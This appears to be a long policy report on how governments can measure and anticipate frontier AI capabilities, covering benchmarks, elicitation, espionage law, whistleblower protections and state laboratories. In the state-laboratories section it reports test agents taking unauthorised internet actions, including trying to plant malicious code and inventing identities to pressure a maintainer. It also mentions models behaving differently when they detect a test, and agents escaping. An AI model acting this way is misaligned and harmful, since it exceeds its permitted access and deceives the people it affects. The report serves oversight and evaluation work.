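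The formula also shows how an easy test can hide a big lead. If two models are 400 points apart, the stronger one succeeds 91% of the time on a task the weaker one completes half the time, which is an obvious difference. But on a task the weaker one completes 91% of the time, the stronger one reaches only 99%. The GPQA scores are all near the top of the scale, where even a big lead produces only a small difference.

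Even so, crowding doesn't explain the whole difference between GPQA and PortBench. Treating each test as a single task and working backwards through the formula gives a gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview of about 36 points on GPQA and about 300 on PortBench. The calculation is rough, and a few faulty GPQA questions would distort it. But it suggests that the two tests measure different abilities, or that GLM-5.2 had an advantage on GPQA, the public test.

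CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties by finding the values that best fit a grid of results. For GLM-5.2's overall score, the grid covered 35 models and 15 benchmarks. Analysts can then express a model's lag in months by looking up when the best American models had the same ability.

The method's main weakness is that it describes each model with a single number. A model that was good at hacking but mediocre at everything else would get a mediocre score, which would mislead a state worried about cyberattacks. CAISI therefore fits a separate scale for cyber tasks.

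### The dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026, CAISI applied the method to V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 (CAISI 2026). By the formula, the 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of completing any given task were about 14 times V4 Pro's. CAISI judged V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, and therefore about eight months behind the frontier. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models that were only two months old.

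DeepSeek's technical paper put its model three to six months behind, a more modest assessment than the paper's choice of tests suggested. Chris McGuire pointed this out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) and thought the estimate broadly consistent with others that gave a seven-month American lead.

Brand and Lambert (2026) published the most detailed criticism of CAISI's figure in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, an issue of their newsletter on open models. They traced the large gap to three tests. V4 Pro scored 32% to GPT-5.5's 71% on the hacking puzzles, 44% to 78% on PortBench, and 46% to 79% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. On the other six tests, it was never more than seven points behind. CAISI had also run V4 Pro on only some of the hacking puzzles and estimated the rest of the score.

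The three disputed tests counted heavily because CAISI gave five subject areas equal weight, and cyber and abstract reasoning had only one test each in the published results. If the weights applied to just the nine tests that V4 Pro took, these three made up half of the total. Epoch AI's index, which uses a different set of tests, showed Chinese models trailing by three to seven months.

Brand and Lambert also objected that CAISI and Epoch AI test models in a simple, standard set-up rather than with the coding tools that developers train their models to use. They argued that such tests can suggest that AI can't yet rewrite a large program in another programming language, when engineers had already used AI to do this with the software project Bun. But Brand thought the best open models were close to the closed ones in real ability, while Lambert thought the closed ones were further ahead.

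The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It also noted that an index from the company Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant gap between the US and China, while CAISI had found a widening one. A political agenda wouldn't by itself make CAISI's measurement wrong, but CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which restricts chip sales to China. A foreign government could therefore reasonably want a second measurement.

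CAISI anticipated part of this criticism by committing to its set of tests before it saw the results, so it couldn't have picked the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. This doesn't answer the objections to the weights or the set-up. The GLM-5.2 results provide a partial check, because they leave out ARC-AGI-2 and still place the best open-weight model level with an American model six months older.

All these estimates fall between three and eight months. The difference matters for judging whether export controls work, but less for a state preparing for an emergency, because even by the longest estimate, it would have less than a year between a capability's first appearance in a public American model and its arrival in one that anyone can download.

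### Kimi K3 and the ability to attack networks

Moonshot AI released its next major model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after the release. The results were narrower than those for GLM-5.2 because UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their cyber tests on the model as Moonshot hosted it.

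ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in part of a web browser and measures how serious an attack it can build from each. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, full control to run programs on the target, while the most capable American models achieved it for an average of 20 flaws. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that, with credit for partial progress, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on this benchmark in the joint assessment but 21.4% in CAISI's own report, so a gap of two or three points between models may reflect only a difference in set-up.

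The second test was to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed, so Kimi K3 probably did less than half of the work in a typical attempt.

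Kimi K3's best attempt is more worrying than its average result. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying the attack, and in one of its ten attempts it completed the whole attack. If one in ten is its true success rate, someone who let it try ten times would have about a 65% chance of at least one success. The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones, because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built route to the target. UK AISI and CAISI still concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

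A government that relied on a single kind of cyber test could easily misjudge a model. In June, security researchers rated GLM-5.2 level with Anthropic's Mythos in some tests of finding bugs, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), which relayed the *Wall Street Journal*. CAISI's low score for the same model on ExploitBench is consistent with this, because that benchmark gives the model the flaw and tests only how well the model can exploit it.

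UK AISI now tracks how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed models on cyber tasks. In July, it estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found it about level with an Anthropic model from five months earlier on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, although neither model completed the hardest one. A state can therefore use tests of a closed model to anticipate what anyone may be able to download, and strip of safeguards, about half a year later.

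### How hard the testers try

All these scores depend partly on the testers' effort. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, and poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. One simple way to improve elicitation is to let the model work for longer. Testers usually limit how long a model works by capping the number of tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes.

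UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured how raising the cap on tokens per task affected models' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The usual rate is 50%, but UK AISI used 80%. On its narrow cyber tasks, the best models' time horizon rose from roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million.

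This happens because longer tasks need more tokens. UK AISI estimates that an AI agent needs thousands of tokens for work that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's work. A token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and the tester may mistake a model that ran out of tokens for one that lacked the ability. No model completed the simulated attack on the company network with a budget below 30 million tokens.

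Larger token budgets help more on some tasks than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical study behind much of UK AISI's account, tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Raising the budget above its usual level increased scores by an average of about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level maths problems, and by about as much on a broad exam of expert knowledge. These gains varied widely, with a spread almost as large as the average. On two software benchmarks, the average gain was about one point or less, because testers already tend to allow large budgets for them. Scores on a medical benchmark barely changed. UK AISI thinks that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, as it can with code.

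The researchers deliberately used simple methods, so even their highest scores are lower bounds on what the models can do. Newer models also gained more from large token budgets than older ones did, so tests with a fixed cap underestimate each new generation by more. Over the past year, progress on UK AISI's cyber tasks looked about 60% faster with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

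Brand expected better elicitation to bring Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro closer to American ones, but it could also widen the gap if the strongest models make the best use of a large token budget. The published scores don't show which effect would be larger. CAISI capped PortBench and the hacking puzzles at a million "weighted" tokens, a measure that largely discounts text the model rereads, so the models could process more than a million tokens in total.

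A state can afford more extensive testing. Five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in UK AISI's narrow cyber set, capped at 50 million tokens per attempt, would use at most about 18 billion tokens. At the price DeepSeek charged for V4 Pro's output, that would cost around $62,000. The actual cost would be lower because the total includes text the model rereads, which is much cheaper than text it writes.

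With open weights, testers can also remove a model's refusals, as a criminal or a hostile state might. CAISI acknowledged this but tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals intact. Leaving them in probably made little difference to the results on building exploits, since GLM-5.2 didn't refuse on any of the ten tasks where CAISI checked. It may matter more in biology, where the model declined some sensitive questions.

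Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, and the House Homeland Security Committee warned that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. A test can therefore provide much stronger evidence that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one.

### Closed models through ordinary accounts

States may not always have strong open-weight models to test. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that makes it harder to release its most capable models openly, as Liu (2026) reported in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* ("DeepSeek issues AI risk policy; open release of its strongest models to face stricter review"). If a model matches or beats the best open-weight model in a risk area such as cyberattack, an internal committee must approve the release of its weights. If it matches the best closed models, DeepSeek's tests must also show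 an adequate safety margin. The policy is voluntary, and DeepSeek remains committed to open weights. But if DeepSeek withheld a model's weights, a state would have to use the company's service to examine the model, as it would with a closed American model.

Any government can pay for a closed model like other customers. In its GLM-5.2 comparison, CAISI reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, but for the capability tests it used special versions of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview that ran without their system-level safeguards. These safeguards are the filters and monitors around a model, not the refusals trained into it, and ordinary customers can't turn them off. CAISI could measure GLM-5.2's abilities without anyone's help, but its estimate of how far GLM-5.2 was behind depended partly on access that ordinary customers don't have.

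CAISI's safeguard tests are closer to what an outsider can do alone, because CAISI left the public filters on for them. It found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions much more often than the American models did. Such a test shows how easily a customer could get dangerous help from a product, but not what the model could do for its developer's staff or for someone who stole the weights.

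An ordinary account works well for testing mathematics, science and most software work, where filters rarely interfere. CAISI's scores suggest that these results are only a partial guide to a model's hacking ability. PortBench and ExploitBench rank the four models in the same order, with Mythos Preview first and GLM-5.2 last. But GPT-5.5 was only about two points behind Mythos Preview on PortBench and more than sixteen behind on ExploitBench, and it was ahead on the hacking puzzles. An outsider who had only the PortBench scores would have judged the two models about equal and missed Mythos Preview's large lead in building exploits.

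Testing through an account also makes it harder to keep a test private, because the questions pass through the developer's or a cloud company's computers. The ARC Prize Foundation calls the ARC-AGI-2 questions that CAISI used "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen them. The developer can also change the model or its filters between tests, and it sells access only to models it has released, which may be much less capable than its best model.

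A developer can close a tester's account, but a determined user can open many more. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had together used more than 24,000 fake accounts and 16 million exchanges to extract capabilities from its Claude models. A government would need far fewer exchanges to run a set of tests, but if it tested under false names, it would risk being discovered, as the alleged campaigns were.

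## The case for intelligence collection and insider reports

A government that tests a rival's model under false names is close to espionage, but it can examine only what the company has released. Intelligence services and insiders can reach unreleased models, internal test results and plans. At the hypothetical company described earlier, only the employee had direct evidence of the dangerous model. Spying is a way for a government to get what such an employee knows without waiting for someone to volunteer it.

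Most of this knowledge now belongs to businesses. In testimony on counterintelligence, David Feith said that much of America's most sensitive technology was in government laboratories and classified programmes during the Cold War, whereas a great deal of it is now in AI companies, chip factories and data centres.

### What each method could reveal

A human source, such as an engineer who agrees to inform, could report that a stronger model exists, how it performed in tests and when the company plans to use it. Such a report would identify the model's developer as well as its capabilities. But large developers restrict information by team, so a source may know one team's results and only rumours about the rest. Recruitment can also take years, so an intelligence service with no source inside a laboratory when progress speeds up probably won't recruit one in time.

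Intercepted communications can capture the views of many people who would never agree to inform, and are good for learning about plans and disagreements. Encryption makes interception harder, and General Joshua Rudd, then the nominee to lead the NSA, acknowledged a "significant challenge" from it in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Additional Prehearing Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd*. Messages inside a laboratory may also never leave its systems. Feldman (2026) writes in *The Collection Fallacy* that analysts increasingly use language models to process raw intelligence. The models help with the volume but can't determine whether an engineer was boasting.

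Access to a developer's network could provide the best evidence. A state could get the documents themselves, including the pretraining loss figures, or, better still, a copy of the weights, which would let it run the unreleased model on its own machines, much as CAISI ran GLM-5.2. Network intrusion is also the most provocative method. A company that finds an intruder can't tell whether a foreign government is measuring a danger or stealing technology, and its own government may treat both as an attack.

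Open sources are the cheapest and carry the least legal risk. Job advertisements show which skills a company lacks, purchases show what it is preparing to build, and financial filings show what it spends. Z.ai and MiniMax, for example, had to disclose their research spending to list their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. A lack of papers can also be informative. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

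The DeepSeek case shows both the promise and the limits of open sources. The company's V3 and R1 models, released in December 2024 and January 2025, surprised senior American officials. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, lists clues that analysts could have followed. Chinese media had profiled the company since 2023, describing its pursuit of human-level AI and its 1,950-square-metre office. Its home city, Hangzhou, offered AI developers up to 250 million yuan a year (about $34 million) towards computing costs. The research firm SemiAnalysis had also written about DeepSeek's abilities several times.

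Most of these clues show only ambition, and many Chinese start-ups with large offices never built anything comparable. The best warning was the preview of its reasoning model that DeepSeek put online in November 2024, two months before R1. Anyone could have tested it. Open sources would mainly have helped officials choose which of many companies' models to test.

### Foreign laboratories and domestic ones

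American law treats foreign and domestic developers differently. Executive Order 12333, which has governed US intelligence work since 1981, defines "US persons" to include citizens and companies incorporated in the United States, except companies that a foreign government directs and controls. Agencies may collect information about US persons only for limited purposes, under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. They also may not ask others, such as an allied service, to do what the order forbids.

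Surveillance inside the United States falls under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. To target an American company, the government ordinarily has to show a special court probable cause to believe that the company is a foreign power or the agent of one. Secretly building a dangerous model doesn't make a company either one. The FBI can investigate domestic crimes, but building a powerful model isn't a crime in itself.

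Section 702 of the same act let the NSA collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant. Congress had set it to expire on 20 April 2026. Even while it was in force, the agencies could not use it to spy on an American laboratory, because it banned "reverse targeting", which means choosing a foreign target to learn about a particular American. In the questions to Rudd, the Senate Intelligence Committee quoted a former Justice Department official as saying that one warning sign of reverse targeting is that the agencies write a lot about the American and little about the supposed target.

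The NSA could still learn about an American model by accident if foreign spies or companies discussed it. Its report would normally hide the American company's name, and an official would have to request it. In a fast-moving emergency, that request could delay the information the official needed most.

Congress may tighten these rules. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a bill that would limit the legal definition of "intelligence" to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, and stop the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office from collecting information on US persons. The committee does want agencies and AI companies to exchange information about foreign threats to the companies, which would take part voluntarily. Even informal contact can be difficult. The Cipher Brief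 complained that intelligence officers must clear "onerous bureaucratic hurdles" before they approach experts in American industry.

The limits exist because agencies abused their freedom. In the 1970s, a Senate inquiry under Frank Church found that they had spied on American citizens, including Martin Luther King Jr., because of their politics. An agency with secret access to the country's AI companies would also have access to the conversations of their more than one billion customers. Anyone who proposes to loosen the rules for AI safety has to explain how to prevent similar abuse on that scale.

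Britain's law, as written, is more permissive. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can, with a judicial commissioner's approval, authorise the interception of a particular organisation's communications if this is necessary for national security and proportionate. The government doesn't have to show any link to a foreign power, so it could seek a warrant against an AI company in London on the ground that its model threatened national security. But most frontier developers are American, and a British operation against one of them could end the cooperation on which much of UK AISI's work depends.

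The United States thus has more freedom to spy on foreign developers than on its own, which have the strongest models. Its agencies may collect intelligence on DeepSeek or Moonshot for national security reasons, but the Chinese models that anyone can test trail the American ones by months. If an emergency began inside an American company, a Chinese intelligence officer would face fewer obstacles under Chinese law to investigating it than an American officer would face under American law. *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the NSA as saying that foreign intelligence services are "actively targeting" AI companies.

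### What is publicly known about spying on AI laboratories

The CIA was already worrying about Soviet work on "artificial-intelligence" in 1964, according to Mulligan's *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026). Since 2025, its leaders have spoken about AI much more openly. In May of that year, deputy director Michael Ellis said the top intelligence priority was China, and in particular helping American companies keep a "decisive technological advantage" in fields such as AI and chips (Axios' *Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says* (2025)). Two months later, The Washington Times (2025) reported that Ellis thought intelligence agencies had historically not monitored technological and economic targets well enough.

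By 2026, CIA officials were using stronger language. John Ratcliffe, the agency's director, said it would not be misplaced to call the capabilities of frontier models "akin to digital nuclear weapons" (CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026)). MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that Ellis told a conference in September that the CIA needed different intelligence targets because much of the relevant information is in the private sector.

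China took Ellis's remarks to be about its companies. Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026) reported that he had called Chinese AI, chip and biotechnology firms legitimate targets, and relayed the Commerce Ministry's demand that the spying stop. CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026) was more cautious, saying that Ellis had "implied" that US agencies were spying on Beijing. Xinhua is a state news agency and has a reason to choose the harsher reading.

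Some former officials want to go further. The Cipher Brief's piece urged the CIA and NSA to devote more resources to foreign technology and called for a central office to coordinate the work. In October 2026, David Cohen, a former CIA deputy director, called for an end to the American ban on economic espionage. He would allow spying only on adversaries such as China and Russia, and would share the results only with designated frontier industries. 观察者网's *CIA前高官直说了：咱们要明着偷中国技术* (2026) ("Former senior CIA official says it outright: let's openly steal Chinese technology") describes the proposal, relaying the *South China Morning Post*.

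A state doesn't need this change to look for an AI emergency. The ban in Executive Order 14086 covers collecting trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage. Finding out whether a Chinese model can design a weapon is a different purpose, even if it requires collecting the same documents. Peter Chase, a former US diplomat, objected that Cohen's plan would invite corruption, because officials would have to choose which companies received something valuable.

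The government may already have begun sharing such intelligence. On 8 December 2026, the *Washington Post* reported that the CIA was briefing leading American AI companies on China's AI work, in an apparent break with long-standing policy (Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026)). The briefings suggest that the CIA knows something the companies don't. They also bring the agency closer to the developers that a state might one day have to investigate.

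Very little of this can be confirmed. Officials have described priorities and targets, but none of their statements shows that an agency has learned what an unreleased model can do. The most specific public finding came in September 2026, when the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency said that Chinese companies were training their models on answers from American models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). That finding need not have come from spying, since American developers can see such activity in their own records and Anthropic had made a similar allegation in February.

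### Insiders who come forward

Unlike a recruited source, a whistleblower chooses what to report and when, and often has a legal right to report it. Whistleblowers are the main way around the limits on domestic spying, since an official who listens to a volunteer isn't conducting surveillance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended clear whistleblower protections because they can reveal information that developers choose not to disclose. Three months later, California enacted SB 53, its law on frontier AI.

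SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents if they report that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, even if the company has broken no law. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Examples include a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. But an engineer who trains the model and has no safety duties is not covered by these provisions and has to rely on California's general law, which protects reports of illegal conduct.

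The EU's whistleblower directive protects more people, including contractors, former staff and job applicants, but only when they report breaches of EU law. It has applied to the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and the EU's AI Office runs an anonymous reporting tool. The AI Act mostly regulates models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover a dangerous model that a San Francisco laboratory keeps internal.

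US Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would fill the largest gaps in SB 53 by protecting all employees and contractors and overriding agreements that waive these rights. Neither chamber had voted on it by the end of 2025, and it lapses in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

| | SB 53 | EU rules | Federal bill |
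| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who | Employees with safety duties | Staff, contractors, applicants, former staff | Employees and contractors |
| What they may report | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Serious danger, security lapses, or breaches of federal law |
| To whom | State Attorney General, federal authorities, managers | Company channels, authorities; the public in limited cases | Regulators, Congress, managers |

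Past disclosures have revealed more about companies' conduct than about their models. In 2024, the *New York Times* learned from insiders that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, and that the company had told neither the public nor the FBI. The same year, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate subcommittee that for long periods hundreds of the company's engineers could have stolen its most advanced models because security was weak. Both reports would help a state judge how easily someone could steal a model, but not how dangerous the model was.

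The best-known leak about an AI capability was hard to interpret. In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had written to the company's board about a discovery called Q*, which could solve school-level maths problems and which they thought might threaten humanity. Reuters had not seen the letter, and another outlet's source denied that the board had ever received it. The work apparently led to o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. The leak therefore gave about ten months' warning of a major advance, though o1 did not threaten humanity. An official who read the report in 2023 could not have told whether it described an emergency or a minor result.

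Confidentiality agreements and equity discourage insiders from speaking. In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the terms and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. Two months later, whistleblowers complained to the US securities regulator that the company's agreements had also discouraged staff from reporting to the authorities. SB 53 now bars such restrictions on the reports it protects. Federal trade secrets law also lets employees give secrets to the government in confidence, but only to report a suspected breach of the law, and building a dangerous model may be legal.

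Owning shares in their company deters employees from reporting on it, and no law can remove that deterrent. A warning that leads a government to stop a company's main project will probably reduce the value of its stock, including the whistleblower's own shares. With Anthropic's share offering ahead, many of its employees may have more at stake than ever just as the company approaches its acceleration threshold. But AI staff can find new jobs easily, and many joined their companies because they worried about the technology.

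### Two Soviet precedents

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. On 20 September, the CIA still estimated that the Soviets could have one by mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably by mid-1953. Analysts had too few sources inside the programme and had misjudged how quickly it could get uranium and build its plants.

Another branch of the government had already found the evidence on 3 September, when an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters. Chemists identified the products of a nuclear explosion and estimated when it had happened, and President Truman announced the test on 23 September. The method worked because an open-air bomb test releases material that cannot be recovered, and because the United States had started regular sampling flights before it expected to need them.

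The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for much longer. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that developed them. Western agencies could photograph some of the sites, but making vaccines takes much of the same equipment as making weapons. In 1979, anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some Western scientists believed them.

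The scale of the Soviet biological weapons program became clear only after October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. British and American inspectors visited four sites in January 1991, but Soviet officials obstructed them and denied having a weapons program. Biopreparat was nearly twenty years old by the time its deputy head, Ken Alibek, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of Pasechnik's account.

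An unreleased AI model is more like the Soviet biological programme than a nuclear test. Its data centre is visible, as the Soviet laboratories were, but the same chips can serve customers or run a dangerous model. When a model shows an alarming capability in an internal test, it produces nothing like the fallout that planes can collect after a nuclear test. The closest equivalent would be traces left on other people's computers by an escaped agent, which a state could find only after the emergency had begun.

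Reporting is easier for an AI engineer in California, who can telephone the Attorney General, than it was for Pasechnik, who had to flee his country to talk. But reports about AI are needed sooner, because models now improve substantially within months, whereas Western governments could tolerate learning about Biopreparat fifteen years late. A state that wants to rely on insiders therefore needs a safe channel for them, and officials who can understand them, before there is anything to report.

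Defectors can also be wrong. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US government told the United Nations that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, largely on the word of an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made them up. American intelligence officers had barely any access to him because Germany controlled it. Alibek's account was more valuable because it matched that of a man who had worked elsewhere in the network and defected three years earlier. For an AI company, the equivalent would be two employees from different teams who independently describe the same model, ideally with test results that a government expert could try to reproduce.

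## The case for state laboratories and expert staff

Advocates of state laboratories argue that evidence is of little use to a government that can't interpret it. Suppose two engineers from different teams at a company give a government matching accounts of a dangerous model, along with a file of test results. An official has to decide whether the results are alarming, but most of the people who could explain them work for the company. Similarly, an analyst who has counted the chips at a site from satellite images needs someone who knows what a developer could train with them. Some advocates also argue that a state whose own staff build and study models can work out part of what developers know without asking them.

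The US government ran into this problem in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved much better at hacking than earlier models. The White House hastily set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos. IFP, a Washington think tank, points out that the government had more than a year's warning of such models, and puts much of the blame on a shortage of experts. Briefings to policymakers were rare and tended to be vague, and nobody had the staff to answer specific questions, such as whether AI systems already running on classified networks had exploitable flaws.

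The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* makes a similar complaint about AI's growing demand for electricity, arguing that a small team of informed analysts could have predicted it years in advance. That is probably right, but power demand is much easier to forecast from public information than the abilities of an unreleased model.

Much of the expert's work is slow reading. According to IFP, evaluators have to read through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to learn whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. An official who sees only the final score would miss both.

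### Staff, money and computers

In September 2026, Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reported an order that the executive branch replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but its tasks have changed little.

| Institution | Staff | Money | Computing power |
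| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI (US) | Less than a third of UK AISI's | About $15 million in fiscal 2026 | Rented cloud servers |
| UK AISI | Over 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations | £66 million a year (about $88 million) | Priority access to public supercomputing worth over £1.5 billion |
| US national laboratories and the Genesis Mission | 17 laboratories with tens of thousands of staff, mostly in other sciences | Over $5 billion announced, across more than 15 agencies | Two new machines with about 10,000 AI chips each, and a larger one to come |
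| Swiss AI Initiative | Researchers at public universities | 20 million Swiss francs in grants, plus machine time | A share of a machine with over 10,000 AI chips |

CAISI's $15 million budget consists of a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so the whole budget would pay for about 43 people if CAISI bought nothing else. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million for a minimal version of its work and $84 million to do everything the administration has assigned it. The larger budget includes only about $6 million for computing, which would pay for a lot of testing but not for training a model near the frontier.

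*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a request to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. CAISI may get less, since a House bill would authorise only $20 million. A procedural rule stopped the bill's sponsors from going higher. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* lists six teams, which it describes as small, and none was hiring at the end of September.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CyberScoop reported that NIST's director would fill in.

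*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a Transformer article, still credits CAISI with some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. But it found that their work had little influence. CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government restricted the model in June, and the result apparently mattered less than a struggle among the president's advisers. Expert staff can help a state recognise an emergency only if somebody with power listens to them.

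British experts work closer to the top of government. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA. DSIT, its parent department, says the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models. OpenAI and Anthropic have published lists of weaknesses that UK AISI found in their recent models. Transformer noted that those lists had no entries from CAISI.

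Funding also affects the quality of the evidence. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes UK AISI as saying that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". If developers withdrew their cooperation, the institute would keep its staff, tests and computers but lose access to unreleased models.

### What the national laboratories add

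The US Energy Department's 17 national laboratories grew out of the wartime atomic bomb project, and three of them still design and maintain nuclear weapons. They can do some tests that CAISI can't. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations only.

Classification matters because whoever tests a model has to know the right answers. If a model describes how to build part of a nuclear weapon, only someone who knows how such weapons work can tell whether the description is dangerous or nonsense. American law treats weapon design information as secret from the moment it is conceived, so a company can't simply hire physicists to write the test. For this reason, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency began testing Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The agency and Anthropic later built a filter that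 separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from ordinary ones. Anthropic had asked for help, but a laboratory could run the same kind of test on an open-weight model using its own computers, without anyone outside seeing the questions.

In chemistry and biology, the state's advantage is smaller because universities and companies have much of the relevant knowledge. The government can still decide what to test and keep the test private. CAISI chose chemistry as the subject of DualChem, a set of 600 questions it developed with the company Scale AI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), which covered its October release, the questions concern procedures that could produce either a useful material or a harmful one. Meta, which builds its own AI models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so the partnership also shows how hard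 it is to find outside expertise with no ties to developers.

The laboratories also have secure buildings, cleared staff and networks with no connection to the internet, which are useful because testing can itself cause an incident. In August 2026, UK AISI disclosed that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer who had to approve it. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the maintainer refused and that the institute found no real harm. A state that wants to study more dangerous models will need better containment than this, and the weapons laboratories have long experience of containing hazards.

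US national laboratories have computers that are large by scientific standards. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, lists two machines with about 10,000 AI chips each, Lux at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Equinox at Argonne in Illinois. Equinox uses Nvidia's B200, which does roughly 2.3 times the work of an H100, so the machine is equivalent to about 23,000 H100s. That is about a fifth of the estimated capacity of the newest building at Google's Omaha site. Argonne is also due to get Solstice, for which Nvidia has announced 100,000 chips. Solstice would roughly match the whole Omaha campus, though scientists from many fields would share it.

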